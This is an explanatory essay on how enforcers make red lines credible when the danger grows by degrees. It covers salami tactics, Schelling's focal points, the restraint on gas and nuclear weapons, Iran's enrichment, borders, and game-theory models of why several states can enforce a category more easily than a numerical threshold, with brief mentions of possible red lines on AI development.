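# How continuous quantities are turned into credible red lines, from nuclear tests to AI

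## What is a red line on a continuous quantity, and why is it hard to believe?

A red line is a limit that a state or group announces, together with a severe response it threatens to make if someone crosses it. The party making the threat is the enforcer, and the party whose conduct it wants to limit is the target. States have drawn red lines around territory, kinds of weapon and nuclear programmes, and people now debate drawing them around the development of artificial intelligence. But much of what enforcers fear grows gradually. A threat to start a fight when a smoothly rising quantity passes some point is hard to believe, because the steps just before and just after that point look so similar. Governments have often dealt with this by attaching the threat or ban to a discrete act instead, such as stationing a missile in a particular country or exploding a nuclear device.

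Definitions of a red line differ on whether crossing it makes a response mandatory or only a risk. *Why Red Lines Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* (The American Interest, 2012) defines red lines as acts or situations that mandate a response. Altman and Miller, who study efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, define a red line as a limit that a state cannot cross without risking a punitive response. The difference matters because of credibility, which is the target's belief that the enforcer can and will respond if the target crosses the line. Often the enforcer is clearly able to respond, but its willingness is in doubt. Slantchev points out in *National Security Strategy* (2014) that carrying out a threat always hurts the one who made it, so the enforcer may have no reason to carry out a threat that has already failed to deter.

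Gould-Davies, in *Putin Has No Red Lines*, calls red lines a bad metaphor because it suggests that a state has defined limits which its opponents could discover and respect. That seems a fair criticism of guessing a leader's unstated limits. It applies less to an announced line, which everyone can read even if nobody is sure that the enforcer will keep to it.

An enforcer may announce a line to warn the target, to commit itself, or to tell third parties when to act. Warning is easiest when the commitment already exists. World Politics Review's *Without Consensus, U.S. Red Lines Can’t Force Action* cites two effective lines, Cold War Berlin and the demilitarized zone in Korea. Both were backed by American forces, so the announcement only had to make the consequences clear. Where there is no such commitment, the announcement has to help create one, usually by putting the enforcer's reputation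 at stake. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Schelling described the United States as having to react in one place because the Soviets would otherwise not believe that it would react in another.

Third parties, including allies, legislators and the enforcer's own officials, need a sign that the moment to act has come. When President Obama announced his red line on Syria in August 2012, he addressed both the Assad regime and "other players on the ground", according to *Red Lines for War* (2015). A statement can work reasonably well as a warning and still be useless as a signal to others. In late 2021 the American envoy for Iran, Robert Malley, said that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort". Brewer and Miller (2021) quote him in *A Redline for Iran?* and then ask which advances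 Washington would actually use force to prevent. Tehran could understand the warning, but no ally could have worked out from it when Iran had come too close.

A quantity is continuous, as the term is used here, if the target can raise it in steps so small that no single step gives the enforcer a new reason to respond. This includes quantities that come in whole numbers, such as tanks in a border district. A state can enrich its uranium a little further, add another kilogram to the stock, or test a bomb of 151 kilotons where it used to test one of 149. An AI developer can train a system that is slightly more capable than the last. A numerical threshold is a line at a point on such a scale, and a qualitative line is a line between kinds of act. Both were in the news at about the same time. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, sets Obama's threat against Syria over the use of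 chemical weapons beside the line that Israel's prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew on a chart at the United Nations to mark a stage of uranium enrichment that Iran must not pass.

### Why no single step is worth a fight

Suppose that a target advances in 100 steps, that the enforcer loses 1 unit of whatever it values with each step, and that it would lose 20 units by stopping the target with force. Fighting is worthwhile to prevent the whole advance but not to prevent any single step, since the enforcer would lose 20 to save 1. If it judges each step on its own, it will let all of them pass and lose 100 when it could have lost 20.

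An enforcer with any foresight will count the steps still to come. In the formal model in *Salami Tactics* (2021), the enforcer accepts a step only when it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it expects to save. But foresight is of limited help, because the enforcer does not know whether there will be another step. Let p be the probability that there will be, and assume that a single fight at any point ends the advance for good. The enforcer can fight now and lose 20. Or it can let this step go, lose 1, and fight only if the target moves again, for an average loss of 1 + 20p. Waiting has the smaller expected loss whenever p is below 0.95. So an enforcer that sees a better than one-in-twenty chance that the target has finished should wait, and at the next step it faces the same choice. Once the target has taken more than 80 steps, less than 20 remains to be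 saved, and the enforcer has nothing to gain by fighting even if it is certain that the target will take every remaining step.

This strategy is weaker for the target than it looks because p does not stay constant. The enforcer should learn something from forty steps in a row. *Salami Tactics* therefore predicts that a state advancing this way will try to calm its rival's fears. It will give respectable reasons for each step, describe its aims as limited, or blame private citizens, which gives arguments to those in the rival government who would rather not fight. The paper also warns that frequent and brazen steps make a state look as if nothing will satisfy it, which is why a patient target pauses between steps.

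The same arithmetic explains why a numerical threshold adds so little. If the enforcer announces that it will fight at step 50, it still loses only 1 from that step, just as it does from steps 49 and 51, and the target knows this. The announcement can add a penalty for doing nothing, because an enforcer that ignores its own stated limit will find it harder to make its next threat believable. Leaving later steps aside, that loss of reputation has to exceed 19 before fighting at step 50 makes sense. It may be that large, but the enforcer can easily back out by saying that it really meant 55, and each such revision makes others more likely to expect another. The American Interest argued in 2012 that the United States, Israel and other governments had kept shifting their lines on Iran's nuclear programme, and that this was eroding their credibility with both Iran and the Gulf states.

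Salami tactics are advances made in steps that are each too small to provoke the response that the whole advance would provoke. *Salami Tactics* traces the phrase to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the late 1940s of getting his rivals to cut off ever larger parts of their own party like slices of sausage. Schelling thought that a child must have invented the tactic. Told not to go in the water, the child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which doesn't yet count as being "in". Then he stands up, without getting any more of himself wet. He wades about at the same depth, then goes a little deeper and explains that his depth averages out. Before long, the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight.

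The parent's rule in this story, "Don't go in the water," seems to forbid a kind of act rather than set a numerical limit, but the child gets around it by finding the part that is still a matter of degree. Slantchev shows the same problem with a threat to fight if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. He imagines Moscow sending military advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the East Germans, then a division to keep order after some border incidents, and then closing the roads to West Berlin. At each stage somebody asks whether this is an invasion, and the answer is always no.

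There is evidence that states do behave like this. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) collects data on land grabs by fait accompli since 1918, in which a state took territory and left the other side to decide whether to fight for it back. Two-thirds of them targeted a gray area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries. The paper also finds that states gain territory this way far more often than by threatening the other side into handing it over. The evidence concerns land, where gray areas show on a map, and how far it applies to uranium stocks or software is a matter of judgement.

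Small steps do not always succeed. Schelling thought that the Soviets had advanced by small steps in Cuba for a long time without noticing that American patience was limited, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response. The enforcer may also attack a state that is advancing gradually before it crosses the line. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran's position between 2023 and mid-2025, lists a preventive attack among the dangers of stopping just short of a bomb.

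An alternative to drawing a line on the scale is to divide the response into small steps. In an essay on bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), Schelling (1980) observed that a donor can hardly threaten to end all foreign aid over a small misuse of funds, but can believably threaten a small cut for each small misuse. In the numbers above, an enforcer that lost one half by undoing each step would have good reason to respond to every step, and its first few responses would make the later ones more credible. Schelling also advised against defining aggression by a critical amount when the danger lies in the accumulation of steps. Where a divided response is available, it is probably better than a line. But it works only if both the offence and the punishment can be divided, and some responses come, in his phrase, "only in the large economy size". Bombing an enrichment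 plant seems to me to be one of these.

### Replacing a point with an act

The other solution, when the response is large and indivisible, is discretization, in which the enforcer ties its threat to an act that either happens or does not, rather than to a point on the scale. Schelling argued that the enforcer should attach its threat to visible deeds rather than intentions, so that the target and any third parties whose opinion counts can tell whether the deed has happened. That may mean forbidding something harmless in itself, as when the police penalise carrying a weapon because they are worried about its use.

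An enforcer can sometimes leave the target no small steps to take. Slantchev interprets the stationing of American troops in Europe this way. The troops could not have won a land war against the Red Army, but the Soviets could not have got past them without an attack so large that it would have been unmistakable.

Choosing a more exact number does not achieve this. An exact number settles whether the target has passed the limit, and leaves open why anyone should fight there and not slightly further on. Schelling gives the case of a union that commits itself to a wage of $2.0714 an hour. The figure could hardly be more precise, and the employer will still ask what is wrong with $2.0244. A union that insists on a principle, such as pay that rises with the cost of living, has a firmer footing even if the principle yields the very same figure, since giving way would mean giving up the principle.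 (Round numbers do somewhat better than odd ones, because they stand out to both sides.)

Discretization is also different from finding a real jump in the danger. If some quantity of uranium turned a harmless state into a nuclear power overnight, the step that reached it would be worth fighting over in itself, and the enforcer would not need a substitute. Whether such a jump exists is a factual question, and people disagree about it. Hymans and Gratias trace the dispute between Obama's line, "no Iranian nuclear weapon", and Netanyahu's, "no Iranian nuclear weapons capability", to this question. They argue that Netanyahu's position rests on the assumption that a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, is essentially equivalent to the bomb itself. An enforcer can discretize without settling the dispute. The parent at the lake knows that ankle-deep water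 drowns hardly anyone and that the danger increases with depth, but draws the line at the water's edge because both parent and child can see when it has been crossed.

An act chosen because it is easy to see may still be the wrong one to forbid. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that the United States and its allies have tended to favor tangible indicators too much, and that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too heavily on where to set a red line. He argues that the same habit led them during the Cold War to focus on the nuclear balance and treaty loopholes rather than on Soviet goals, which would have shown whether either mattered.

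Iran's nuclear programme shows why it can be hard to choose where to draw a red line. Brewer and Miller wrote in December 2021 that international inspectors could report that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent usual in weapons, and that Iran was probably about a month away from having enough material for a bomb. Making a weapon that a missile could carry would probably take another year or two, but inspectors do not track that work, and other states would find it much harder to detect and stop. Outsiders can therefore see when Iran crosses a line on enrichment, but the scale has few natural stopping places. A line on building the weapon would be closer to what they fear, but they might well miss the crossing.

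Altman and Miller found that scholars had written almost nothing about how to choose among red lines, and asked which weaknesses in each a target could exploit. One weakness is that a line may be incomplete, meaning that the target can respect it and still do most of what the enforcer fears. A red line at nuclear testing is incomplete, even though a test is about as unmistakable an act as a state can commit. A government that never tested could still continue enriching uranium and assemble a bomb of a simple design.

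## Why do some lines serve as stopping places and others not?

If no single step along a scale is worth a fight, an enforcer needs another reason to make a stand at one point rather than the next. Schelling found one in what each side expects the other to do. Chapter 3 of *The Strategy of Conflict* is about adversaries who limit a war without negotiating openly, and one of its examples is a retreating army that reaches a river.

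Two sides in a negotiation usually have a range of outcomes that both prefer to no agreement. Anywhere in that range, at least one side would concede a little more to avoid failure, and the other side often knows it, so neither can convince the other that it will stop conceding simply by saying so. How long each side holds out depends on what it thinks the other will insist on, and the other is making the same guess. These guesses can settle on a focal point, an outcome that each side expects the other to expect because it is unique, simple or familiar from an earlier agreement. They will not settle on a point that differs from its neighbours only by degree, because a side that stopped there could not explain why it did not concede slightly more.

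On open ground one mile looks much like the next, so an enemy who has watched an army retreat ten miles expects it to retreat an eleventh. At a river, both commanders see a place to stop, each knows that the other sees it, and each expects the retreating army to make a stand there. If the army gives up the river too, there is no later place where anyone would expect it to turn and fight. The general may care little about the riverbank, but leaving it would invite the enemy to keep coming. Schelling makes the same point about a negotiator who has been demanding 60 percent. He can hold at 50, but if he comes down to 49 the other side will assume he will keep sliding.

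The river also helps the advancing army, which can push its opponent back that far without seeming to want the whole country. If the enforcer doubts that the target will stop at the line, it has less reason to let the target get that far.

People choose rivers as stopping places even on paper, so the difficulty of crossing them may not be the only reason armies stop there. Schelling gave respondents a map and asked each to command one of two forces. Each wanted as much land as possible without a battle, and each had to draw a line for its troops without talking to the other side. The forces would clash if their lines overlapped or left a gap. Twenty-eight people drew their line exactly along the river. The 15 who did not drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings among them matched. A road could have served as well, but the map had several roads and only one river.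 The sample was informal and no real troops were at risk, so the result is stronger evidence that people can find such a line than that generals will fight for it.

### "Some gas" and "no gas"

The armies of Europe did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War, although they could have agreed on many other rules. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints extracts from the chapter of *Arms and Influence* in which Schelling lists some of them, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only by the defending side, only in projectiles, or only after a warning. Some of these might have made sense, and many might have favoured neither side. But "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. A government guessing which rule its enemy had in mind would probably have guessed wrong, and a wrong first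 guess might have ended all restraint. "No gas" was the one rule that nobody had to work out. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed gas in war, but Schelling thought the treaty only gave both sides a rule they could keep if they chose to, since the real sanction was that the other side would use gas too.

He then applies the argument to nuclear weapons. If a government may use ten, why not eleven? If it may use them only on troops, how close to a village can the troops be? Perhaps one bridge is important enough to justify a bomb, but a second target will be almost as important. A small nuclear bomb need not do more damage than conventional bombs with the same explosive power, so the line between nuclear and conventional weapons does not mark a sudden increase in harm. His answer is that everybody knows the difference anyway. In a preface to the 2008 edition, Schelling counted five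 or six wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them.

The gas case is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader commenting on the extracts at Isegoria argues that gas shells were of little use to an artillery commander, who would rather have had more high explosive. If that is right, the armies gave up little by not using gas, and they might also have kept to a less obvious rule. The nuclear case is stronger evidence, because governments did not use nuclear weapons even in wars they were losing. Schelling gives the Soviet war in Afghanistan as an example.

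### How far apart the lines must be

The argument amounts to a condition on the enforcer's choice. It will fight at a line if

(harm expected after conceding) − (harm expected after holding) > cost of fighting.

In the earlier illustration, the enforcer loses 1 unit at each of 100 steps and would lose 20 in a fight. If both sides now see 30 and 60 as the only natural stopping places, an enforcer that holds at 30 expects to lose 30 units in all. If it concedes there, both sides will expect its next stand at 60, so it would lose another 30. That is more than it would lose in a fight, so the target should believe its threat to fight at 30.

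The threat fails at 35, but only if we drop the earlier assumption that one fight ends the advance for good. Nobody regards 35 as a stopping place, so even if the enforcer wins a fight there, the target will expect it to give way the next time, and both will still expect it to make its stand at 60. The enforcer would lose 20 by fighting at 35 and keep only one step, and the target knows it won't fight for that.

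The threat at 30 is credible only because a threat at 31 would not be. If the enforcer could make an equally lasting stand at 31, it would give up only one step by conceding at 30 and would then be in the same position as before.

A line at a focal point can fail too. If the second stopping place is at 45 instead of 60, with none after it, the enforcer loses only 15 steps by conceding at 30. That is a smaller loss than a fight, so it will let the target cross the line at 30 and go on to 45. It will fight at 45, because conceding there would mean losing the other 55 steps.

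A line's credibility depends on the next place where both sides expect the enforcer to fight, which may not be the next conspicuous stopping place. With stopping places at 30, 45 and 60, the enforcer would not fight at 45, because 60 is only 15 steps further on, but it would fight at 60, where 40 steps are at stake. If both sides see this, they will expect a concession at 30 to lead to 60, and the line at 30 becomes credible again. But an enforcer would be unwise to rely on two governments having that much foresight in a crisis.

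An enforcer that would lose a lot by responding should therefore want few, widely spaced lines. It should also be careful about suggesting compromises. An official who says in advance that 45 might be tolerable gives both sides a new point at which to expect enforcement, and may undo the threat to respond at 30.

### Does one concession have to lead to the next?

The calculation assumes that conceding at 30 moves everyone's expectations to 60. If this happens only with probability q, and the enforcer otherwise loses just one step, its expected loss is 1 + 29q, which exceeds 20 only if q is above about 0.66. If the next stopping place were the end of the scale, at 100, q would only have to be above about 0.28. The less likely the slide is, the wider the gap to the next stopping place must be for the expected loss to exceed 20.

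During the Cold War, many people treated the American and Soviet homelands as the last line, beyond which there would be no restraint. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara rejected this in 1962. He proposed that even a major attack on the other side's military bases could spare its cities, so that both governments would still have something to lose and a reason to stop. In the extracts at Isegoria, Schelling also doubted that a battle between Soviet and American infantry would have to become a general war just because people believed it would. But he thought such beliefs could be partly self-fulfilling. If everyone is convinced that the first nuclear explosion will lead to many more, each side will be braced for escalation after the first, which makes escalation more likely.

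Planning for what happens after a breach can make the breach more tempting. Schelling imagines two people in a plane who could agree in advance on where to meet if they had to jump. One of them may refuse to discuss it, because the other will be more careless with the plane if he is sure they can find each other. Schelling thought the Soviet Union might likewise refuse to prepare for a limited nuclear war, because the United States would be less willing to start one if it could not count on limits. McNamara's plan might have saved cities once a war had begun, but it could also have made crossing the first line more tempting by offering a second place to stop.

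A more basic objection is that the two sides may read the same move differently. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), a political blog, uses the example of destroying a quarter of Hanoi. The attacker may think he has shown both power and restraint, but the blog argues that neither the message nor the state receiving it is that clear. This seems right about graduated bombing, where the victim has to infer an intention from an amount of damage. The objection is weaker against a line between some and none, because each side has less to interpret. Even there, a government can know that the enemy has crossed a line without knowing what he wants next.

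States also fight when nobody has crossed a line. In the chapter that Isegoria excerpts, Schelling attributes China's entry into the Korean War mainly to its need to keep American forces from conquering the whole of Korea. He found no incident or sudden change in American conduct that could have set it off. China may have expected to lose so much by staying out that it did not need a focal point.

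### Who decides what stands out?

Which points stand out depends on more than the scale itself. Schelling thought that poets might be better than logicians at finding them. He gave people maps and asked where they would go to meet a partner they could not contact. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the 11 people who chose the house all met, and the four who chose a crossroads each went to a different one. On other maps, with many houses and one crossroads, most people went to the crossroads. They were looking for a place that was the only one of its kind.

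This gives some power to whoever describes the problem. In another of his puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without talking. Most of them paid in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people on both sides chose an even split, because there were now too many principles to choose from. He noted that a negotiator who dislikes the obvious outcome can deliberately obscure it by finding several definitions for every term. A target that wants to weaken a red line can use the same method.

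Outsiders can also supply a focal point. In one puzzle, a man had lost $16 and a mediator suggested that the finder keep $5 and return $11. All 15 respondents settled on those amounts. They had no reason to think the split especially fair, but it was the only one proposed.

Past conduct seems to matter more than official descriptions. According to the extracts at Isegoria, the United States would have had a strong case for using nuclear weapons in Korea, even without a military need, if it had wanted people to see them as ordinary weapons. It did not use them, and that set the precedent. Schelling recalls that nuclear weapons officially became "conventional" under President Eisenhower. Yet in 1964 President Johnson told reporters there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, citing nineteen years without their use. Erasing the line would have required using a nuclear weapon, not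 just changing doctrine.

Laboratory work suggests that people do not always coordinate on a difference in kind, even when they can see it. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, paid pairs of American students $5 if they picked the same item from a list of three without talking. When the list was James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 percent picked Tianjin, the only item that was not an American president. When it was Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Tianjin, only 22 percent did. The students could see the difference, since 80 percent identified Tianjin when asked to find the odd one out, but they seem to have stopped using it to coordinate when the list had two famous names. Replacing Tianjin with the more famous Shanghai did not help much, as choices then spread almost evenly over all three items.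 An enforcer who draws a line between two kinds of act should therefore check whether a better-known point nearby, such as a round number, will distract people from it.

Different groups may also look for different things when they try to coordinate. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe earlier experiments by Bardsley and colleagues, in which 44 percent of Dutch participants chose Mannheim from a list that also included four capitals (Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid). In the English group, 61 percent chose Paris from a list of Calais and four capitals. The comparison is rough because the lists differed, but the Dutch seem to have looked for the odd one out and the English for the most famous place. Each method worked fairly well within its own group, but a Dutch player and an English player using them would often have chosen different places. The two sides of a red line may have the same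 problem, since they usually come from different countries.

### What if the line favours one side?

Schelling expected the disadvantaged side to accept the line quite often, because that side would have nothing else to propose. In one of his puzzles, three people labelled A, B and C each wrote those letters in an order of their choice. If all three orders matched, the person whose letter came first got $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Nine of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's and 14 of 16 C's wrote ABC. The C's chose it because they expected the others to, although any other order except BAC would have paid them more.

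Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses a simple game to explain why someone might accept a rule that favors someone else. Two people can each claim a piece of property or defer. If one claims and the other defers, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets nothing. If both claim, they fight and each loses 1. When both regard the first person as the owner, the second does best to defer, because claiming would get him −1 instead of 0. If they have no such understanding and act symmetrically, in equilibrium each claims 90 percent of the time. They then fight 81 percent of the time, and on average neither gains anything. An unfair rule can therefore hold as long as each side is confident that the other will follow it.

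Experiments suggest that this confidence is fragile. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested how well people coordinate when they prefer different outcomes. Participants were asked to imagine a game with a randomly matched University of Chicago student. Each player had to choose between the Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building, and both would win money if they chose the same one. In one version, each would win $100. In others, one player would win $100 and the other $101 or $110, with each player doing slightly better at a different building. When the prizes were equal, players often chose the same building. When they differed by just one dollar, the Sears Tower's fame helped players coordinate much less, and many pairs failed to match.

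Schelling's own figures support this. When he asked people to choose heads or tails, trying to match a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two people drawn at random would have matched about 75 percent of the time. When matching on heads paid A $3 and B $2, and matching on tails reversed this, 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's still chose heads. The chance of a match was then about 58 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from tossing coins. Schelling was right that most B's still chose heads, but the minority on each side who chose tails was enough to make matching much less likely. People matched more often in the ABC puzzle, probably because alphabetical order is a much stronger convention.

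Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes improved coordination on the prominent option when both players stood to win the same amount, but made no difference when the players' prizes differed. This is discouraging for red lines, since an enforcer and a target will hardly ever be equally happy with the same line.

Agreement is in some ways harder to reach in these games than in diplomacy, because the players choose once, are usually strangers and cannot talk. Governments can state a line in public, repeat it for years and point to occasions when both sides respected it. But they can also lie about what they will accept, and they have far more than a dollar at stake in where the line falls. The experiments give good reason to distrust a line that depends on its prominence alone. An enforcer whose preferred line goes against the target's interests should expect to need a public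 announcement and some history of holding that line.

### Evidence from borders

Borders are the best-studied lines of this kind outside the laboratory. Schelling treated the national boundary as a rough divide between threats that others believe even when nobody states them and threats that a government has to make believable. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had first calculated whether it was worth it. Schelling's argument applies to existing borders and doesn't explain how states choose new ones.

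Carter and Goemans (2011), in *The Making of the Territorial Order*, collected data on the new international borders created by secession, partition and force in the twentieth century. They argue that states usually adopt an earlier administrative frontier, such as the edge of a province, rather than a line that follows nationality or would be easy to defend. In their account, this solves a short-term bargaining problem, because the parties need a line to agree on, and a long-term coordination problem, because people on both sides need to know where one authority ends and the other begins. Later research finds that borders drawn along old administrative frontiers become stable much faster than other new borders.

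This fits the theory well, but some of the stability of old provincial boundaries may come from the difficulty of moving them, and not from shared expectations about where each side will stop. Officials, courts and tax collectors have often worked up to these boundaries for decades, so moving one disrupts their work in a way that moving an arbitrary line would not.

History can also supply too many possible lines. *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* finds that territorial claims made since 1815 emerged more often and sooner in areas where borders had varied more, leaving many historical precedents. The paper's tests indicate that a tendency toward military conflict does not explain this pattern. When a government insists on one old border, its neighbour can make an equally good argument for another a few miles away.

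## Why can several enforcers act on a category but not on a number?

So far the enforcer has been a single state, but many responses work only if several states join in. A target can get around trade sanctions if one of its large trading partners ignores them, and a government that imposes them alone bears the cost for little effect. Each government therefore has to guess what the others will do, as well as find out what the target has done. In their MIT course *Insights from Game Theory into Social Behavior*, Hoffman and Yoeli asked students why the red line in Syria was chemical weapons and not 100,000 deaths. In *Why norms are categorical* (2018), Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues argue that if governments measure a quantity separately, even tiny errors can stop them from punishing together when it passes a set number, though they could still punish together over a kind of act. This explanation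 does not depend on one line standing out more than another.

### Two governments with slightly different estimates

Suppose two governments learn that a third has been killing its own civilians. Each estimates the deaths on its own, then decides whether to punish without consulting the other. The payoffs to each government, taken from a worked example in Hoffman and colleagues' draft, are as follows.

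| | The other punishes | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Punish** | a = 4 | b = 0 |
| **Abstain** | c = 2 | d = 4 |

The model assumes that a is greater than c and d is greater than b, so each government wants to do whatever the other does. If a government thinks the other will punish with probability x, it expects ax + b(1 − x) from punishing and cx + d(1 − x) from abstaining. Punishing is better when x is greater than

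p = (d − b) / (a − c + d − b).

Here p is 4/6, so a government will punish only if it is at least two-thirds sure that it won't be punishing alone. The payoffs do not depend on how many people died.

Suppose the two governments have a rule to punish any regime that kills more than 10,000 civilians, and each government's estimate of the deaths can be wrong by up to 1,000 in either direction. A government whose estimate is exactly 10,000 cannot tell whether the other's is higher or lower, so it sees a 50 percent chance that the other will punish. Its expected payoff is 2 from punishing and 3 from abstaining, so it abstains.

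A government with an estimate of 10,200 sees only about a 60 percent chance that the other's estimate is above 10,000. It needs an estimate of about 10,367 before the chance reaches two-thirds. Both governments can work this out, so each now expects the other to punish only above 10,367. But a government with an estimate of 10,367 thinks the other is as likely to be below this new limit as above it, so it now needs an estimate of about 10,734 to be confident enough to punish. Each round of this reasoning raises the limit by another 367 deaths. After 28 rounds the limit has passed 20,000, and it keeps rising until the governments never punish at all.

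Better intelligence does not solve the problem. If the estimates were accurate to within 10 deaths, each round would raise the limit by fewer than 4, but the eventual outcome would be the same. If p were below one half, the limit would fall until the governments punished everyone. The limit stays where they set it only if p is exactly one half or their estimates contain no error.

Real officials do not reason through 28 rounds, so Hoffman and colleagues also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread and a few players try others at random. With p above one half, the average limit still crept upwards until hardly anyone punished. Governments could therefore reach the same outcome by trial and error, but they would need many trials, and mass killings that call for joint punishment are not that common. A numerical rule might last for some time only because nobody has tested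 it near the limit.

This problem is separate from salami tactics, in which the enforcer lets a step pass because it is not worth a fight. Here, a government might want to punish a regime that had killed 10,001 people but hold back because it can't be sure that the other government would act too.

Rephrasing the number as a yes-or-no question does not help either. "Did the regime kill more than 10,000 people?" has only two answers, but a government that estimates 10,050 deaths knows that its estimate is barely above the threshold and that the other government may well have answered no.

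### Why a kind of act is easier

Suppose the rule forbids chemical weapons. Each of the two governments sends its own team to test for residue, and each test gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. Before testing, both governments think there is a 20 percent chance that the regime used chemical weapons.

In 1,000 such cases, the regime would have used chemical weapons in 200. A government would get a positive test in 190 of these and a false positive in 40 of the other 800, for a total of 230 positives. In about 182 of the 230, the other government's test would also be positive. So a government with a positive test is 79 percent sure that the other has one too, which is above the 67 percent it needs to punish. It expects about 3.2 from punishing and 2.4 from abstaining. After a negative test, it sees only a 6 percent chance that the other will punish, so it abstains. The rule holds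 because no test result falls between positive and negative. Several governments can therefore enforce a rule like Schelling's "no gas", which is also easy to guess.

The difference can be larger when more governments have to act. In the version of the model with many witnesses, a government whose estimate is exactly at the numerical limit considers every possible number of partners equally likely. If there are ten governments and sanctions need at least seven of the other nine, it sees a 30 percent chance of getting enough partners. With the chemical test, a government with a positive result would see a chance of about 82 percent.

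Categories don't always work. If the prior chance of a chemical attack were 5 percent instead of 20, the same test would produce as many false positives as true ones. A government with a positive result would then see only a 50 percent chance that the other had also got a positive result, and it would abstain. Reducing the test's error to 1 percent would raise that chance to 83 percent. Enforcers who want to forbid something rare therefore need a very reliable way to detect it.

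Governments also have to agree on what belongs in the category. In Slantchev's story about Soviet troops moving into East Germany, each government could see the tanks but still be unsure whether the others would call the move an invasion, which is the same doubt that an estimate of 10,050 produces.

Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues derive a general condition in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, a later version of the work. Enforcers can hold a line if a government thinks the chance that the other government will punish is below p when its own evidence is just short of the line, and above p when its evidence is just past it. This jump in the estimated chance usually occurs when the line is a category but not when it is a number.

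A number works as well as a category if no cases fall near it. If regimes always killed either fewer than 5,000 people or more than 15,000, estimates accurate to within 1,000 would always show which side of 10,000 a regime was on. But such a gap may not last, because a target that knows the limit has good reason to go right up to it.

A coarse scale falls between the two. Suppose two governments each rate a violation from 1 to 10, with an error of at most one point, and punish at 5 or above. A government with a reading of 5 thinks there is a 67 percent chance that the other's reading is also 5 or more. With a reading of 4, it thinks the chance is 33 percent. The rule can therefore hold for any p from 0.33 to 0.67, which only just includes the example above. On a 20-point scale with errors of up to two points, the range shrinks to between 0.40 and 0.60. On a 100-point scale with errors of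 up to ten points, it is roughly 0.48 to 0.52.

The number of points an error can span matters here, not the length of the scale. A 100-point scale would work as well as the 10-point one if errors never exceeded one point. Rounding off a finer measurement doesn't help if the governments can still see the unrounded number, for the same reason that a yes-or-no question about 10,000 deaths didn't help.

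### When a number does work

An enforcer that doesn't need partners can enforce a numerical limit. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which sues companies whose emissions push pollution above a set level. The agency's measurements contain errors too, but it doesn't need to predict whether a second agency will sue at the same time. This may explain why numerical limits are common in domestic law but cause trouble between states.

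Numbers can also work if enforcers commit themselves in advance, and it may be enough for one of them to do so. Suppose the law requires the first government to punish whenever its own estimate exceeds 10,000 deaths. The second will then punish above about 10,367. It has no reason to go higher because the first government's limit is fixed, so the thresholds stop rising after one round, though the gap of 367 deaths remains.

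The harm may also give governments a reason to act, which the basic model leaves out. Suppose that punishing, alone or together, is worth one extra unit for every 20,000 people the regime has killed. At 10,000 deaths, a government that sees a 50 percent chance that others will punish too expects 2.5 units from punishing, including the extra half unit, and 3 from abstaining, so it still abstains. At 20,000 deaths it expects 3 from either, so a limit of 20,000 is stable. If the governments had agreed on 10,000, their actual limit would gradually rise towards 20,000, and if they had agreed on 30,000, it would gradually fall towards 20,000.

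This is a standard result in the theory of global games, a branch of game theory that Hoffman and colleagues drew on. In a global game, each player sees some important fact with a small private error, and each player's best choice depends on both that fact and what the others do. Economists have used such games to study bank runs, where a depositor wants to withdraw her money if she expects others to do the same. If everyone could see the bank's condition perfectly, a run and no run would both be possible across a range of conditions. With small private errors, there is only one threshold at which depositors run.

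So several enforcers may be able to act on a number, but their payoffs determine which number, and it need not be the one in the treaty. This is probably the more realistic version of the model for enforcers facing a danger that grows with the quantity. The limit that holds may be much higher than the one they would have chosen together.

Dividing the punishment into small steps helped a single enforcer against salami tactics, but it doesn't solve the problem when there are several enforcers. Hoffman and colleagues also considered sanctions of varying size, where each government cares about how its own sanctions compare with the other's. They again found that the governments could not hold a threshold, except with rather special payoffs.

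### Do people actually punish this way?

The historical examples fit the theory but do not test it. Hoffman and colleagues note that President Obama did little while Syria's government killed roughly 100,000 civilians, then considered war when it used chemical weapons. They think he was right to see the rule against chemical weapons as the one that could last. But Obama did not carry out the strikes in 2013, so Syria is at best an example of governments talking about a category rather than acting on it.

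A simpler explanation for rules against kinds of act is that people find them easier to notice, describe and remember. Hoffman and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation but doubt that it is all of it, because governments keep to such rules even when the stakes are high and officials have plenty of time to think. Their example is the battle of Iwo Jima, where President Roosevelt did not use chemical weapons even though his military advisers argued for them. Unlike the simpler explanation, their theory predicts that people should care more about categories when punishment depends on others than when they act for themselves.

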